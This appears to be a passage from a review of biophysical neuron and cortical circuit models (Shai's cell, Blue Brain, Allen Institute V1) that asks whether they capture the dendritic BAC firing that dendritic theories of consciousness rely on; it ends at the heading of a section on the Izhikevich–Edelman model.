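When Shai and colleagues halved the calcium conductance in the apical dendrite, the same combined input again produced a single spike rather than a burst. But when they held the soma below its threshold, halving the conductance made little difference to the soma's voltage. Someone testing the cell only with weak inputs could easily miss that its burst mechanism had stopped working.

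They also varied the number of synapses in both places and looked for a formula that gives the cell's firing rate. The best one was

$$f(n_B, n_T) = \frac{M(n_T)}{1 + e^{-(n_B - T(n_T))}}$$

where $n_B$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of active basal and tuft synapses. For a fixed amount of tuft input, the rate follows an S-shaped curve as basal input grows. $M$ is the highest rate on that curve, and $T$ is the basal input at which the cell reaches half of it. More tuft input raises $M$ and lowers $T$. Adding or multiplying separate effects of the two inputs fitted the simulations less well, though the gap narrowed when Shai and colleagues removed three quarters of the calcium conductance.

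The rise in $M$ matches apical amplification. The fall in $T$ goes slightly beyond amplification, because tuft input can make the cell fire rapidly when basal input alone would produce no spikes. But tuft input with hardly any basal input still has little effect in this model, so the model mostly supports Marvan and colleagues' account.

### Reducing the cell to two compartments

To save computing time, modellers have looked for the fewest compartments that still produce BAC firing. *Action potential initiation in a two-compartment model of pyramidal neuron* (Yi and colleagues, 2017) uses one compartment for the soma and basal dendrites and one for the apical dendrite. A single conductance, $g_c$, joins them, and the model cell has five variables. Whyte and colleagues' model of perceptual switching has the same basic layout.

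Such a cell keeps the two zones that can spike separately and the current between them, but it loses the branches. Two inputs to the tuft have the same effect whether they arrive on the same branch or on opposite sides of the tree, so NMDA spikes on separate branches cannot sum. The position of an inhibitory synapse along the dendrite no longer matters either, and a modeller has to add any delay due to distance by hand.

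For some questions this loss is harmless. *Inhibition as a Binary Switch for Excitatory Plasticity in Pyramidal Neurons* used a simplified cell to study when inhibition can cancel each kind of spike, and the main results held up in the full Hay model. The window for cancelling a spike was about 1 ms for a back-propagating spike and more than 5 ms for a calcium spike. A single apical compartment might also satisfy apical amplification, since Marvan and colleagues think all tuft input adds up to one voltage. But Shai and colleagues' formula leaves out too much for either dendritic theory. It gives a firing rate over 100 ms and contains no dendrite, calcium spike or 5 ms window.

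In a two-compartment cell, apical–somatic coupling can be switched off simply by setting $g_c$ to zero. But $g_c$ represents the thickness and length of the dendrite, which anaesthetics don't change when they uncouple the cell, so lowering $g_c$ would reproduce the effect of anaesthesia without its mechanism. Suzuki and Aru suggest that the coupling may actually be controlled through calcium released inside the cell.

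The Hay model comes somewhat closer because it includes a potassium channel that acetylcholine closes in living neurons. Too many of these channels in the apical dendrite can help prevent calcium spikes, so someone could imitate a drop in acetylcholine by increasing the density of the channels. But the published model keeps that density constant and has no receptors to change it, so it lacks the switch that dendritic integration theory requires, even though it can produce BAC firing.

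### From slices to waking brains

Nearly all the data behind these models come from slices, where most long-range axons have been cut and background activity is low. Dendrites do fire in intact animals. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (1999) reports large calcium signals and complex spikes in the apical dendrites of rats during whisker stimulation. How often and when BAC firing happens in a waking brain is much less certain.

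Even in slices, synaptic input was less effective at triggering calcium spikes than current injected through a pipette. When Larkum and colleagues paired stimulation of layer 1 axons with a somatic spike, only three of ten cells produced a full calcium spike. In the others, the stimulation also activated inhibitory cells, and the calcium spike was small or absent until the researchers weakened inhibition with drugs.

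Background activity could also change the timing. Hay and colleagues imitated an "up state", a period when a cortical cell receives a lot of input, by injecting a constant 0.42 nA current into the lower apical dendrite of their model. The time window for BAC firing shrank from about 25 ms to 5 ms, but the bursts grew from three spikes to five. The steady current had partly disabled the dendrite's sodium channels, so back-propagating spikes arrived about 15 mV smaller. The narrower window is a prediction of the model, and an earlier slice experiment with intense dendritic input had found no such narrowing. A constant current also only crudely imitates input from thousands of synapses.

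The cell's firing type isn't fixed either. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that the usual division of layer 5 cells into regular and bursting types does not hold in living animals, because firing patterns change with background activity and therefore with vigilance. A model with constant parameters represents at most one of these states, and most of the models above represent a brain slice with little background activity.

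Hay and colleagues left out NMDA spikes because they lacked data on the receptors, and left out local sodium spikes in the dendrites to keep the search manageable. Later models have filled some of these gaps. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration*, a modelling study from 2026, tracks sodium, NMDA and calcium spikes across the dendrites of a layer 5 cell under heavy synaptic input. In parts of the dendritic tree, sodium spikes became more common just before the soma fired. Unlike a model driven by two pipettes, a model like this can show which local events lead to a burst.

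### Rat cells and human cells

Human layer 5 neurons differ from rat ones in their electrical properties as well as their size. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, recorded from the dendrites of human cells in slices and found lower densities of ion channels, spread over a larger surface. The dendrites could spike, but they excited the soma less than rat dendrites do, and the cells burst less. *Increased Electrical Compartmentalization Observed in Human Cortical Neurons*, an account from Mass General, where some of the researchers work, attributes the greater loss of voltage in human dendrites to their length. Signals spread about equally well along the dendrites of both species but have farther to travel in humans.

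Other evidence suggests more continuity between rodents and humans. According to *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*, human layer 5 has the same two main classes of pyramidal cell as rodent layer 5, one projecting below the cortex and one mainly within it, and the electrical differences between the classes are similar in humans and rodents. However, *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents* cites gene-expression data suggesting that the cells that project below the cortex, which include the thick-tufted cells, are relatively much rarer in humans.

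These findings are a problem for dendritic integration theory, because apical–somatic coupling seems to be weaker in the one species that can report being conscious. The theory's supporters can reply that a slice lacks the neuromodulators of a waking brain, and that human cells may couple well when acetylcholine and thalamic input are present. Nobody has tested this in the dendrites of an awake person. On present evidence, a model of human cortex that uses the Hay cell's channel densities probably has stronger coupling than real human tissue.

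## Reconstructing a piece of cortex: the Blue Brain microcircuit

The Hay model simulates one cell in isolation. Simulating a circuit of such cells takes thousands of them and millions of synapses, and researchers have measured only a tiny fraction of these in any piece of rat cortex. The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in 2005 at the Swiss university EPFL, tried to work out the rest from rules. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's best-known result, a model of about 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from the area that handles touch on the hind limb in two-week-old rats.

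### From recordings to cells

The group had recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices. The stain was good enough for an expert to classify 2,052 of them by shape, and the group digitally reconstructed 1,009 of those in three dimensions. Using this data and published reports, the group identified 55 types of shape. Slicing cuts off branches, so a program regrew the missing ends. It then made varied copies of each cell by changing the angles and lengths of its branches.

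Firing patterns came from recordings of more than 3,900 cells. The inhibitory cells had ten patterns. All the excitatory cells got a single pattern, continuous firing that gradually slows, because excitatory cells in rats this young showed no significant bursting. Combining shapes with patterns gave 207 types of neuron. An evolutionary search like the one Hay and colleagues used then set the densities of up to 13 kinds of ion channel. About 40% of the resulting cells passed a further test with stimuli the search had not used.

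Published neuron densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the synapses in the tissue. Markram and colleagues counted again and found about 109,000. They also found that 13% of the neurons were inhibitory, which they call broadly consistent with earlier reports, though some other estimates are higher. The model's main result depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition, so an error in this percentage could affect it.

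Hind-limb cortex has no visible columns that could set the width of the model. Markram and colleagues widened a cylinder until the density of dendrites at its centre levelled off, at a radius of 210 µm, and converted it to a hexagonal prism of the same cross-sectional area so that copies would fit together. The prism runs through all six layers, about 2.1 mm, and holds about 31,000 neurons. For each position, a program picked a cell at random from the 8% whose branches best suited that depth.

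### Synapses from touching branches

Nobody had a wiring diagram of this tissue. Instead, the group looked for every place where the axon of one model cell came close enough to another cell to form a synapse, and found about 638 million. Most of these can't be real synapses. If they were, a typical small inhibitory cell in the upper layers would connect to almost every pyramidal neuron around it. A program therefore removed most of them in three rounds:

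1. It deleted a random share of all the contacts, which got rid of connections with implausibly many synapses.
2. It deleted every connection that had too few contacts, because connected cortical neurons usually share several synapses.
3. It deleted more whole connections at random, until the spacing of synapses along the axons and the share of connected pairs were realistic.

The measured density of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses form, limited how many contacts the model could keep, and about one in 17 remained. The finished circuit has roughly 37 million synapses in 8 million connections, and each neuron sends output to 255 others on average. Excitatory connections average 3.6 synapses each, and inhibitory connections average 13.9.

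Each synapse also needed a strength and a response to repeated use. The model has 1,941 types of connection, and for the vast majority no one had measured the conductance. Markram and colleagues filled the gaps with averages over broad classes and with rules, for example that synapses between pyramidal cells always weaken when the sending cell fires repeatedly. Where measurements existed, the published conductances produced responses that were too small at the soma. The group raised these conductances about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones, until the simulated responses matched the real ones. For ten connection types not used in this adjustment, the correlation between simulated and real responses was 0.6, which is well above chance but accounts for only about a third of the variation.

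From the free space on the dendrites, the group also estimated that axons from outside the prism should form another 147 million synapses, four times as many as the model contains. The implied total of 184 million agrees well with a separate estimate of 182 million from electron microscopy. A real neuron in this tissue would therefore receive about 80% of its synapses from cells that the model leaves out, including most of the long-range input to layer 1.

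### The effect of calcium

Markram and colleagues injected a steady current into the cell bodies to replace some of the missing input. The whole network then fired in bursts about once a second, starting in layer 5 and spreading to the other layers, much as slices of real cortex do.

The Blue Brain team then put seven copies of the circuit side by side to form a virtual slice of 139,834 neurons, and varied the calcium level. A spike releases transmitter at a synapse only some of the time, with a probability that depends on the calcium concentration outside the cell. Slice experiments typically use 2 millimolar (mM), but the fluid in a living brain has about 0.9–1.1 mM, rising to 1.2–1.3 mM as an animal falls asleep. In the model, lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 mM weakened excitation much more than inhibition and changed the ratio between them by a factor of about 3.5. At low calcium, the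 bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly and out of sync with each other.

The group then repeated the test in real brain slices, recording with a grid of electrodes, and the bursts gave way to irregular firing there too. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the group ran the simulation before the slice experiment.

The change is abrupt, and it always occurred between 1.23 and 1.31 mM in versions of the model with cell densities and layer heights from five different animals. At 2 mM, a single spike in each of four thalamic fibres was enough to set off an all-or-nothing wave across the entire circuit, whereas at 1.25 mM the response grew with the number of fibres and stayed near the point of stimulation.

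This change bears only a limited resemblance to the switch between sleep and waking that several theories of consciousness require. The model has no neuromodulators, and the experimenter sets the calcium level by hand for all synapses at once. The model also does not reproduce the alternating active and silent periods of cortical cells in deep sleep. Markram and colleagues suspect that this may require the thalamus, other cortical areas, neuromodulators or cells that generate their own rhythm.

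### Checks against living animals

The group tried to reproduce several experiments on living animals without adjusting any parameters to fit them, a strategy they call "zero tweak". In one, a pulse in 60 thalamic fibres simulated a whisker flick. Most responses came within 10–20 ms, and inhibitory cells responded first, as in anaesthetised rats, though fewer cells reduced their firing in the model than in the rats. In another, groups of three layer 5 neurons repeatedly fired in precisely timed sequences, as they do in rats. A third test compared cells that fire in step with the surrounding population ("choristers") and cells that don't ("soloists"). The model had both, but apparently too many choristers.

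"Zero tweak" is a little generous, because the group ran all of these tests at calcium levels near the point where the network's activity changes. The timed sequences appeared at 1.25 mM but disappeared at 1.0 mM, the normal level in a waking brain. Part of this mismatch may not matter, since the whisker data came from anaesthetised animals, but a model of waking cortex should still work at the waking calcium level.

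Many of the animal findings came from adults, other cortical areas or other species. Javier DeFelipe, a senior author of the 2015 paper, later asked in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* what one can learn from a simulated circuit that is incomplete or mixes data from different regions. His group's answer was that the model had captured fundamental properties of all neocortex. Another possibility is that some of the tests are easy to pass. In the model, for example, inhibition closely tracks excitation and cancels it, which keeps neurons from firing together. Alfonso Renart and colleagues showed in 2010 that a far simpler network can do this.

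### From one column to eight regions

Blue Brain's later model covers eight regions of the rat somatosensory cortex, which is all of it except the part that serves the whiskers. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) describe its structure in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, and Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe its activity in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*.

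| | 2015 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 31,000 | 4.2 million |
| Types by shape | 55 | 60 |
| Types by shape and firing pattern | 207 | 208 |
| Reconstructed cells behind them | 1,009 | 1,017 |
| Synapses between model neurons | 37 million | 13.2 billion |
| Estimated share of synapses missing | 80% | About two thirds |

So the model grew about 140-fold from nearly the same number of reconstructed cells. The main addition is 4.1 billion synapses between regions. Reimann and colleagues could not derive these from contacts between branches, because axons reconstructed from slices are unreliable beyond about a millimetre. They instead used data on how strongly each region projects to the others and in which layers the axons end. Some of the new axons follow a feedback pattern and end mainly in layers 1 and 6. This is a step towards the long-range input to layer 1 that dendritic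 theories require, although this input comes only from other touch areas.

Without input from the rest of the brain, the new model was silent. Isbister and colleagues gave each cell a fluctuating excitatory conductance $g$ at the soma:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g - g_0}{\tau} + \sqrt{D}\,\chi(t)$$

The first term pulls $g$ back towards its mean $g_0$ over a time $\tau$. The second adds random noise $\chi$, independent for each cell, with $D$ setting the size of the fluctuations. The group tuned the mean separately for nine populations, such as the excitatory cells of layer 5, until their firing rates were in the same proportions as in recordings from animals. The nine means and one parameter for the noise level made ten free parameters. The group did not readjust the synapses to get the right network activity.

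The new model used 1.05–1.1 mM calcium, which avoided the main problem with the 2015 tests. Isbister and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings on a simulated whisker flick, and in 21 of them the response timing was close to that in rats. They then used one combination for a series of more complicated experiments.

The most interesting of these concerns layer 4. Silencing the excitatory cells of layer 4, which is done with light in mice, weakened the response of layer 2/3 to a whisker movement in both mice and the model. But silencing a cell affects everything it connects to, so the mouse experiment can't show which route matters. In the model, Isbister and colleagues cut only the synapses from layer 4 to the pyramidal cells of layer 2/3 and left layer 4 firing. The response fell almost as much as when layer 4 was silenced, so in the model the effect is direct and does not pass through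 inhibitory cells. The model did less well in a test based on an experiment in mouse visual cortex. One class of inhibitory cells behaved much as in the mice, but no cell in a second class responded reliably to contrast, whereas some did in the mice.

At full size, the model was less stable. It ran normally when the target firing rates were 25% of those recorded in animals, but at 30% it broke into bursts across the whole network. Isbister and colleagues argue that true average rates are about 30% of those recorded, because electrodes tend to miss quiet cells. They read the bursting as a prediction that this cortex can't sustain higher rates, but it could just as well be a fault in the model. When they stimulated the forelimb region at a stable setting, activity traveled along the new connections to a distant region but stayed in layer 6 there.

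### Whether the layer 5 cells show BAC firing

Neither Markram and colleagues nor Isbister and colleagues report BAC firing in the network. It is doubtful in the 2015 model because the group fitted the excitatory cells to recordings of cells that hardly burst, taken from two-week-old rats, whereas the Hay model was based on a cell from a 36-day-old rat. The fit used data on back-propagating spikes, but Markram and colleagues don't mention calcium spikes among its targets. Voltage also faded faster along the model's apical dendrites than in adult rats, by a factor of $e$ every 174 µm instead of every 273 µm, apparently because young dendrites are thinner.

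The newer thick-tufted cell models are better because their back-propagating spikes and synaptic potentials shrink with distance about as they do in recordings. Both are preconditions for BAC firing, but they don't guarantee it. Isbister and colleagues list dendritic processing among the questions for later work.

Even if the cells can produce BAC firing, the simulated input gives them little opportunity to do so. The noise that replaces input from the rest of the brain enters at the soma, so it can't provide context to the tuft. Isbister and colleagues suggest spreading the noise over the dendrites in future simulations.

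The thalamus is also only half there. The 2015 model had fibres from one thalamic nucleus, the ventral posteromedial, which relays touch. The new model adds fibres from the posteromedial nucleus, the one whose silencing uncoupled layer 5 cells in Suzuki and Larkum's mice. But nobody had measured the physiology of these synapses in enough detail, so Isbister and colleagues copied it from the first nucleus, and the connection to layer 5 excitatory cells seems to have come out too weak. The fibres also carry spikes fixed before the simulation starts. Cortical activity can't change them, so there is no thalamocortical loop. (Blue Brain modelled the thalamus separately.)

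Both models also leave out glia, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, and gap junctions, which connect some neurons electrically. Markram and colleagues also list blood vessels, neuromodulation and plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that underlies learning, among their model's omissions. For dendritic integration theory, the most serious of these omissions is neuromodulation, because acetylcholine helps control apical–somatic coupling.

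### The case against building in so much detail

Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, doubted that such complexity would produce insight. In *The Use and Abuse of Large-Scale Brain Models* (2014), he and Oliver Trujillo argued that a large model should be closely tied to behaviour and that its builders should be able to vary its level of detail, rather than fix one "correct" level and expect interesting behaviour to emerge. Unlike the Blue Brain circuit, which performs no tasks, Eliasmith's own model, Spaun, performed several simple ones with 2.5 million point neurons.

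Markram and colleagues reply that simpler models have not explained why cortical neurons and synapses are so varied, and that one detailed reconstruction can serve many different experiments. The layer 4 experiment supports the second point, but a point-neuron network with the same wiring would have allowed the same cut. The calcium result doesn't obviously need dendrites either. Justifying the dendrites requires a result that disappears without them, and neither the 2015 tests nor most later ones provide one.

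Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who maps neural connections with electron microscopes, objected in his book *Connectome* (2012) that simulating a brain faithfully requires knowing its actual connections, which Blue Brain had guessed. Markram and colleagues answered that mapping alone might never supply enough data, and that their wiring rules did better than counting contacts between neurons. A 2015 electron microscope study had found more synapses per connection than simple contact would predict, and the same analysis of the model gave a similar result.

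The MICrONS project's map of a piece of mouse visual cortex allowed a fuller test. Reimann and colleagues compared their model with the map and found no sign that excitatory cells follow extra rules. The model also correctly predicted where on other cells one class of inhibitory neurons forms synapses. But it underestimated the share of synapses that parvalbumin cells, another inhibitory class, make on and near the soma, and it did not predict that VIP cells mostly contact other inhibitory neurons.

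The group built a second version with these preferences, and Isbister and colleagues ran it. Inhibitory cells now inhibited one another more and needed more outside input to reach their normal firing rates. After a whisker flick, responses were much stronger in layer 2/3, slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and later in every layer. Synapses from parvalbumin cells were fewer but more effective because they were closer to the soma. This effect does depend on the model neurons having branches.

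Seung was therefore right about part of the wiring. The original rules had missed that some inhibitory cells preferentially inhibit other inhibitory cells, and apical amplification relies on these cells.

### The Human Brain Project

The dispute became political when the European Union chose the Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of around a billion euros over ten years. Markram led it, and simulating the brain was among its central aims. In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred others signed later. They called the project too narrow, criticised its management and asked for an independent review. A plan to move much of the work on cognition out of the project's core had prompted the letter. Many signatories said they would boycott the project's partner grants if nothing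 changed.

The project's leaders replied that they were building shared computing tools for neuroscience, and that work on cognition would continue through partner grants. A mediation committee largely sided with the critics in March 2015, and the project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee that Markram headed. The circuit paper appeared in *Cell* that October. The letter was about priorities and management, so it isn't a verdict on the model, but it shows that many neuroscientists thought a large bottom-up simulation was premature. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023.

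### What became of the models

Blue Brain, which the Swiss government funded separately, closed in December 2024. The two papers on the eight-region model came out in final form in January 2026. Development of the software moved to the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that gives researchers online access to the models and tools.

The 2015 circuit was only partly open. Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues (2015), in *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*, describe a website with its data and individual cell models. ModelDB, a public repository of neuron models, lists the portal as *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal (Markram et al. 2015)*. Isbister and colleagues say that other groups can use the new model in ways they could not use the 2015 one. The new release includes the simulation software and a seven-column piece of the model with 211,712 neurons, in both the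 original and the rewired version.

Several studies have used the model. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* simulates about 210,000 of the neurons, with both kinds of wiring, to find which cells produce the electrical signal that a whisker flick causes at the scalp. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* looks for groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together, and notes that the model cells still lack most of their synapses. Because the code and the seven-column piece are public, a group with enough computing time could inject current into the tufts of the thick-tufted cells and test whether they show BAC firing.

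## Choosing the level of detail: the Allen Institute's models of mouse visual cortex

Researchers can test what dendrites contribute to a simulated circuit by building the same circuit without them. The Allen Institute for Brain Science did this for the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models* (2020), Billeh, Cai and colleagues describe building the network twice from one wiring graph, first with compartmental cells, which include dendrites, and then with point neurons. They compared the two versions with each other and with recordings from awake mice.

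### One graph, two kinds of cell

According to the Allen Institute, every neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same position, inputs and targets. The network is a cylinder about 1.7 mm wide and 0.86 mm high. Layer 1 has one class of inhibitory cell. Layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 each have one excitatory class and three inhibitory classes, named Pvalb, Sst and Htr3a after the genes that mark them. The network uses more than 100 different cell models to represent these 17 classes.

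All the excitatory cells of layer 5 are therefore in one class, including the thick-tufted cells, which are the most important ones for the dendritic theories.

Even the "biophysical" version consists mostly of point neurons. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* (Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues, 2023) describes a later revision of the model with 230,924 neurons. Only the 51,978 in the central core have branches. The other 77% are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in a ring around the core. Without the ring, cells at the edge of the core would lack many of their normal inputs.

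The point-neuron version uses *generalised* leaky integrate-and-fire cells. A common form is

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -\frac{V - E_L}{R} + I_{\text{syn}} + \sum_j I_j, \qquad \frac{dI_j}{dt} = -k_j I_j$$

The voltage $V$ drifts back to its resting value $E_L$ at a speed set by the capacitance $C$ and the resistance $R$, while the synaptic current $I_{\text{syn}}$ raises or lowers it. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, resets $V$ and adds a fixed amount to each after-spike current $I_j$, which then fades at the rate $k_j$. These currents let the cell slow its firing under steady input, which the plain leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can't do.

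### A thalamus that only sends

Both versions receive visual input through a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye. The model turns any image or film into spikes in 17,400 LGN units, which excite the V1 cells. A second source represents the rest of the brain and fires randomly at a constant average rate of 1,000 spikes per second.

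In a living mouse, layer 6 of V1 projects back to the LGN. In the model, the LGN units respond only to the image, so cortical activity cannot change their output. Rimehaug and colleagues went further and replaced the LGN model with recorded spikes. They had recordings of 1,263 LGN neurons from 32 mice, each covering 75 flashes of light, and for every simulated trial they drew 17,400 spike trains at random from this pool.

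In all these versions, therefore, the thalamus sends input to the cortex but receives none back. The LGN is also a core-type relay nucleus, so the model has no equivalent of the matrix loop that dendritic integration theory requires. The background is constant, so it does not represent any difference between waking and sleep.

### Tuning the synapses

Billeh and colleagues took what they could about cells and connections from published work and from the institute's own large surveys. They then tuned both networks until the activity resembled the recordings. Much of the testing used drifting gratings, patterns of stripes that move across the screen. Many V1 cells prefer stripes at a particular angle, and some respond much more when the stripes move one way than when they move the other way. A common index of direction selectivity is

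$$\text{DSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{opp}}}{R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{opp}}}$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the firing rate for the preferred direction and $R_{\text{opp}}$ the rate for the opposite one. A cell that responds equally to both scores 0, and a cell that responds to only one scores 1.

Rimehaug and colleagues report that the tuned model's firing rates and its selectivity for orientation and direction were consistent with the recordings, although the simulated V1 responded rather slowly when a stimulus appeared.

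By tuning the model, Billeh and colleagues also arrived at rules for which cell classes connect and how strongly, which they offer as predictions for experimenters to test. Such rules can depend on what the cells respond to. For example, synapses may be stronger between cells that respond most to similar angles. Work on an earlier Allen Institute model of layer 4 alone, with 45,000 neurons, had already suggested that such rules were critical for matching the recordings.

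Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) describe a later V1 network of about 67,000 neurons in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*. The network uses wiring data from electron microscopy. They trained it with a simulator that calculates how changing each synapse would affect the network's error, as in the training of artificial neural networks, so they did not have to adjust synapses by trial and error. Training took about ten hours on one graphics processor. Although they trained the network only on brief responses to drifting gratings, it also responded realistically to natural scenes.

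Ito and colleagues then removed the biological limits on how synaptic strengths were distributed. The network could still produce the right activity, but the wiring rules that had emerged with those limits in place no longer held. So a good match to recorded activity is weak evidence that a model has the right wiring, and Billeh and colleagues' rules need direct tests on real synapses.

### What the agreement is worth

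Billeh and colleagues conclude that the compartmental and point-neuron versions perform similarly "at the level of firing rate distributions". This is a fairly loose standard. One way to measure it is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov similarity, which Rimehaug and colleagues later used to compare the model with mice:

$$S = 1 - \max_x \left| F_1(x) - F_2(x) \right|$$

$F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of cells in each population that fire at $x$ spikes per second or less. $S$ is 1 if the two distributions are identical, even if the cells swapped rates with one another or fired at quite different times. Since every neuron in one Allen network has a counterpart in the other, a cell-by-cell comparison would be a much stricter test.

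Billeh and colleagues also tuned both versions towards the same recordings, which helped their results agree. The versions share a wiring graph, but their synaptic strengths aren't interchangeable. In the point neurons, a synaptic current directly changes the cell's only voltage. In the compartmental cells, a synapse opens a conductance somewhere on a branch, and much of its effect can fade before it reaches the soma. Tuning can make up for this loss by strengthening the synapse.

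The comparison therefore supports leaving out the branches only for firing rates in this network under these stimuli, and only if the modeller adjusts the synapses to compensate. The layer 4 model gave a slightly less favourable result. After drastic simplification, it still did well on many measurements, but its numerical agreement with experiments got worse.

### Passive branches

Comparing the two versions can't show whether active dendrites make a difference, because neither version has them. Rimehaug and colleagues describe the compartmental cells as having passive dendrites, with voltage-dependent channels at the soma.

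This follows from how the Allen Institute built its library of 170 cell models. Experimenters recorded from the somas of neurons in slices of adult mouse V1 and reconstructed each cell's shape. The modellers first fitted the passive properties of the branches to the cell's response to a very brief pulse of current. They then added ion channels to the soma only, and an evolutionary search adjusted the channel densities until the model matched up to 12 features of the recorded firing, such as the width of the spikes and the time before the first one. The median model had an average error of 0.59 per feature on Hay and colleagues' scale, a close fit. Many of the models also predicted spike timing reasonably well in response to a noisy current that the search had not used.

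About half of the models use channel equations based on those in the Hay model. But the Allen cells have only a leak conductance where the Hay cell has its calcium hot zone, so BAC firing is impossible in this network. Although Sst cells can still inhibit the dendrites, and other inhibitory cells can inhibit the Sst cells, as apical amplification requires, the dendrites have no calcium spikes for this inhibition to control.

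The modellers chose this design partly to save computing time, and they acknowledged that it would affect how the cells combine their synaptic inputs. The design also explains the result of the paired comparison, because a passive dendritic tree mostly weakens, delays and smooths its inputs, and a point neuron with retuned synapses can reproduce much of that.

A fair test of the dendritic theories would need a third version of the network, with the same graph and active apical dendrites in layer 5. The institute's database offers models with channels in their dendrites, but they were built from the same somatic recordings, which Hay and colleagues found barely constrain the apical dendrite. Shai and colleagues' model of a bursting cell would be a better starting point because they adjusted it to match layer 5 cells from mouse V1.

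### A signal that depends on the branches

Passive dendrites do matter for the electric signal that experimenters record outside the cells. The slow part of this signal, the local field potential, comes mainly from synaptic currents. Researchers can compare it at many depths to estimate the current source density, a map of where current enters cells (sinks) and where it leaves them (sources). When an excitatory synapse opens on an apical dendrite, positive charge flows in there and an equal current leaves elsewhere on the same cell. In a point neuron, both currents are in the same place and cancel.

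Rimehaug and colleagues used recordings from mice shown a bright flash that filled their visual field. In a typical mouse, a brief sink appeared in layer 4 about 40 ms after the flash. A longer-lasting sink followed in layers 5 and 6 at about 50 ms, and another appeared in layers 1 to 3 at about 60 ms, with a source below it. The pattern varied a good deal among the 44 mice with usable data, and the component that the researchers took as typical explained half of the variance.

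To score the model, they calculated the least "work" needed to move its sinks and sources into the typical positions. They scaled the result so that the most unusual mouse scored 1. The original model scored 1.84, so its pattern was further from the typical one than that of any mouse. They then changed it in two stages:

| | Original model | Synaptic strengths adjusted | Feedback added |
|---|---|---|---|
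| Distance from the typical current pattern | 1.84 | 1.26 | 0.41 |
| Firing-rate similarity before the flash | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Firing-rate similarity at 35–60 ms | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Firing-rate similarity at 60–100 ms | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The similarity figures are averages over five cell populations. In the first stage, Rimehaug and colleagues weakened the excitatory synapses onto Pvalb cells by 30% and multiplied other connections within V1 by factors between 0.2 and 2.5. This brought the firing rates within the range found among mice, but the pattern of current remained an outlier, which spikes alone would not have revealed.

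In the second stage, the researchers added feedback from the lateromedial area, a higher visual area, again by replaying recorded spikes. They placed the feedback synapses on the apical dendrites of layer 2/3 cells, the tufts and basal dendrites of layer 5 cells, and some inhibitory cells. They also moved some synapses in layer 6 closer to the soma, so the better score can't be attributed to feedback alone. But when they ran the model with feedback as its only input, the synapses on layer 2/3 cells produced the missing sink near the surface and a source below it.

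The dendritic theories emphasize this kind of long-range input, and it reaches the right part of the cell, the tufts. But the tufts are passive, so the input can't trigger a calcium spike there. The input spikes are also replayed, so V1's activity can't change them.

When Rimehaug and colleagues moved all the excitatory synapses of the layer 4 excitatory cells to the basal dendrites, the cells' contribution to the current pattern roughly doubled, but their firing rate hardly changed. Moving the synapses to the apical dendrites increased the contribution further but lowered the firing rate.

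The current map disappears if one removes the neurons' branches, and few of the Blue Brain tests could offer a result that depends on the branches in this way. The map is also useful for interpreting recordings. *Uncovering population contributions to the extracellular potential in the mouse visual system*, for example, uses the revised model to test a method for working out which groups of cells produce the signal. But the program calculates this signal from the membrane currents, and the signal has no effect on the model neurons. The map is therefore a good reason to include dendrites in a model of a recording, but a much weaker reason to think that dendrites change what the circuit does.

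### From point neurons back to branches

Other projects have built on the Allen models. The institute supplied data for a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. In *Data-based large-scale models provide a window into the organization of cortical computations*, Chen, Scherr and Maass (2023) trained a V1 model on tasks.

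The institute now uses the point-neuron version to help build the detailed one. In *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks*, Herrera, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted generalised integrate-and-fire models to 6,460 mouse and human cells. They also propose tuning a network with point neurons first, because this is faster and simpler, and then converting it to a detailed network. To do this, they match each point neuron to a branched cell and replace the network's parameters with their biophysical equivalents. For each pair of source and target, they then calculate a factor that converts the strength of a synaptic current into a conductance, which they use to build the detailed network. They tried this on the V1 model, choosing factors that reproduced the point neurons' firing rates, and then fine-tuned the result against recordings.

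The method relies on the two levels of detail being nearly interchangeable. A fixed factor works if a synapse has much the same effect whatever other input the cell receives, which is a reasonable approximation for a passive dendritic tree. It would fail for Shai and colleagues' cell, because there the effect of tuft input depends on how much basal input arrives with it.

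## Adding the thalamus and long-range connections: the Izhikevich–Edelman model

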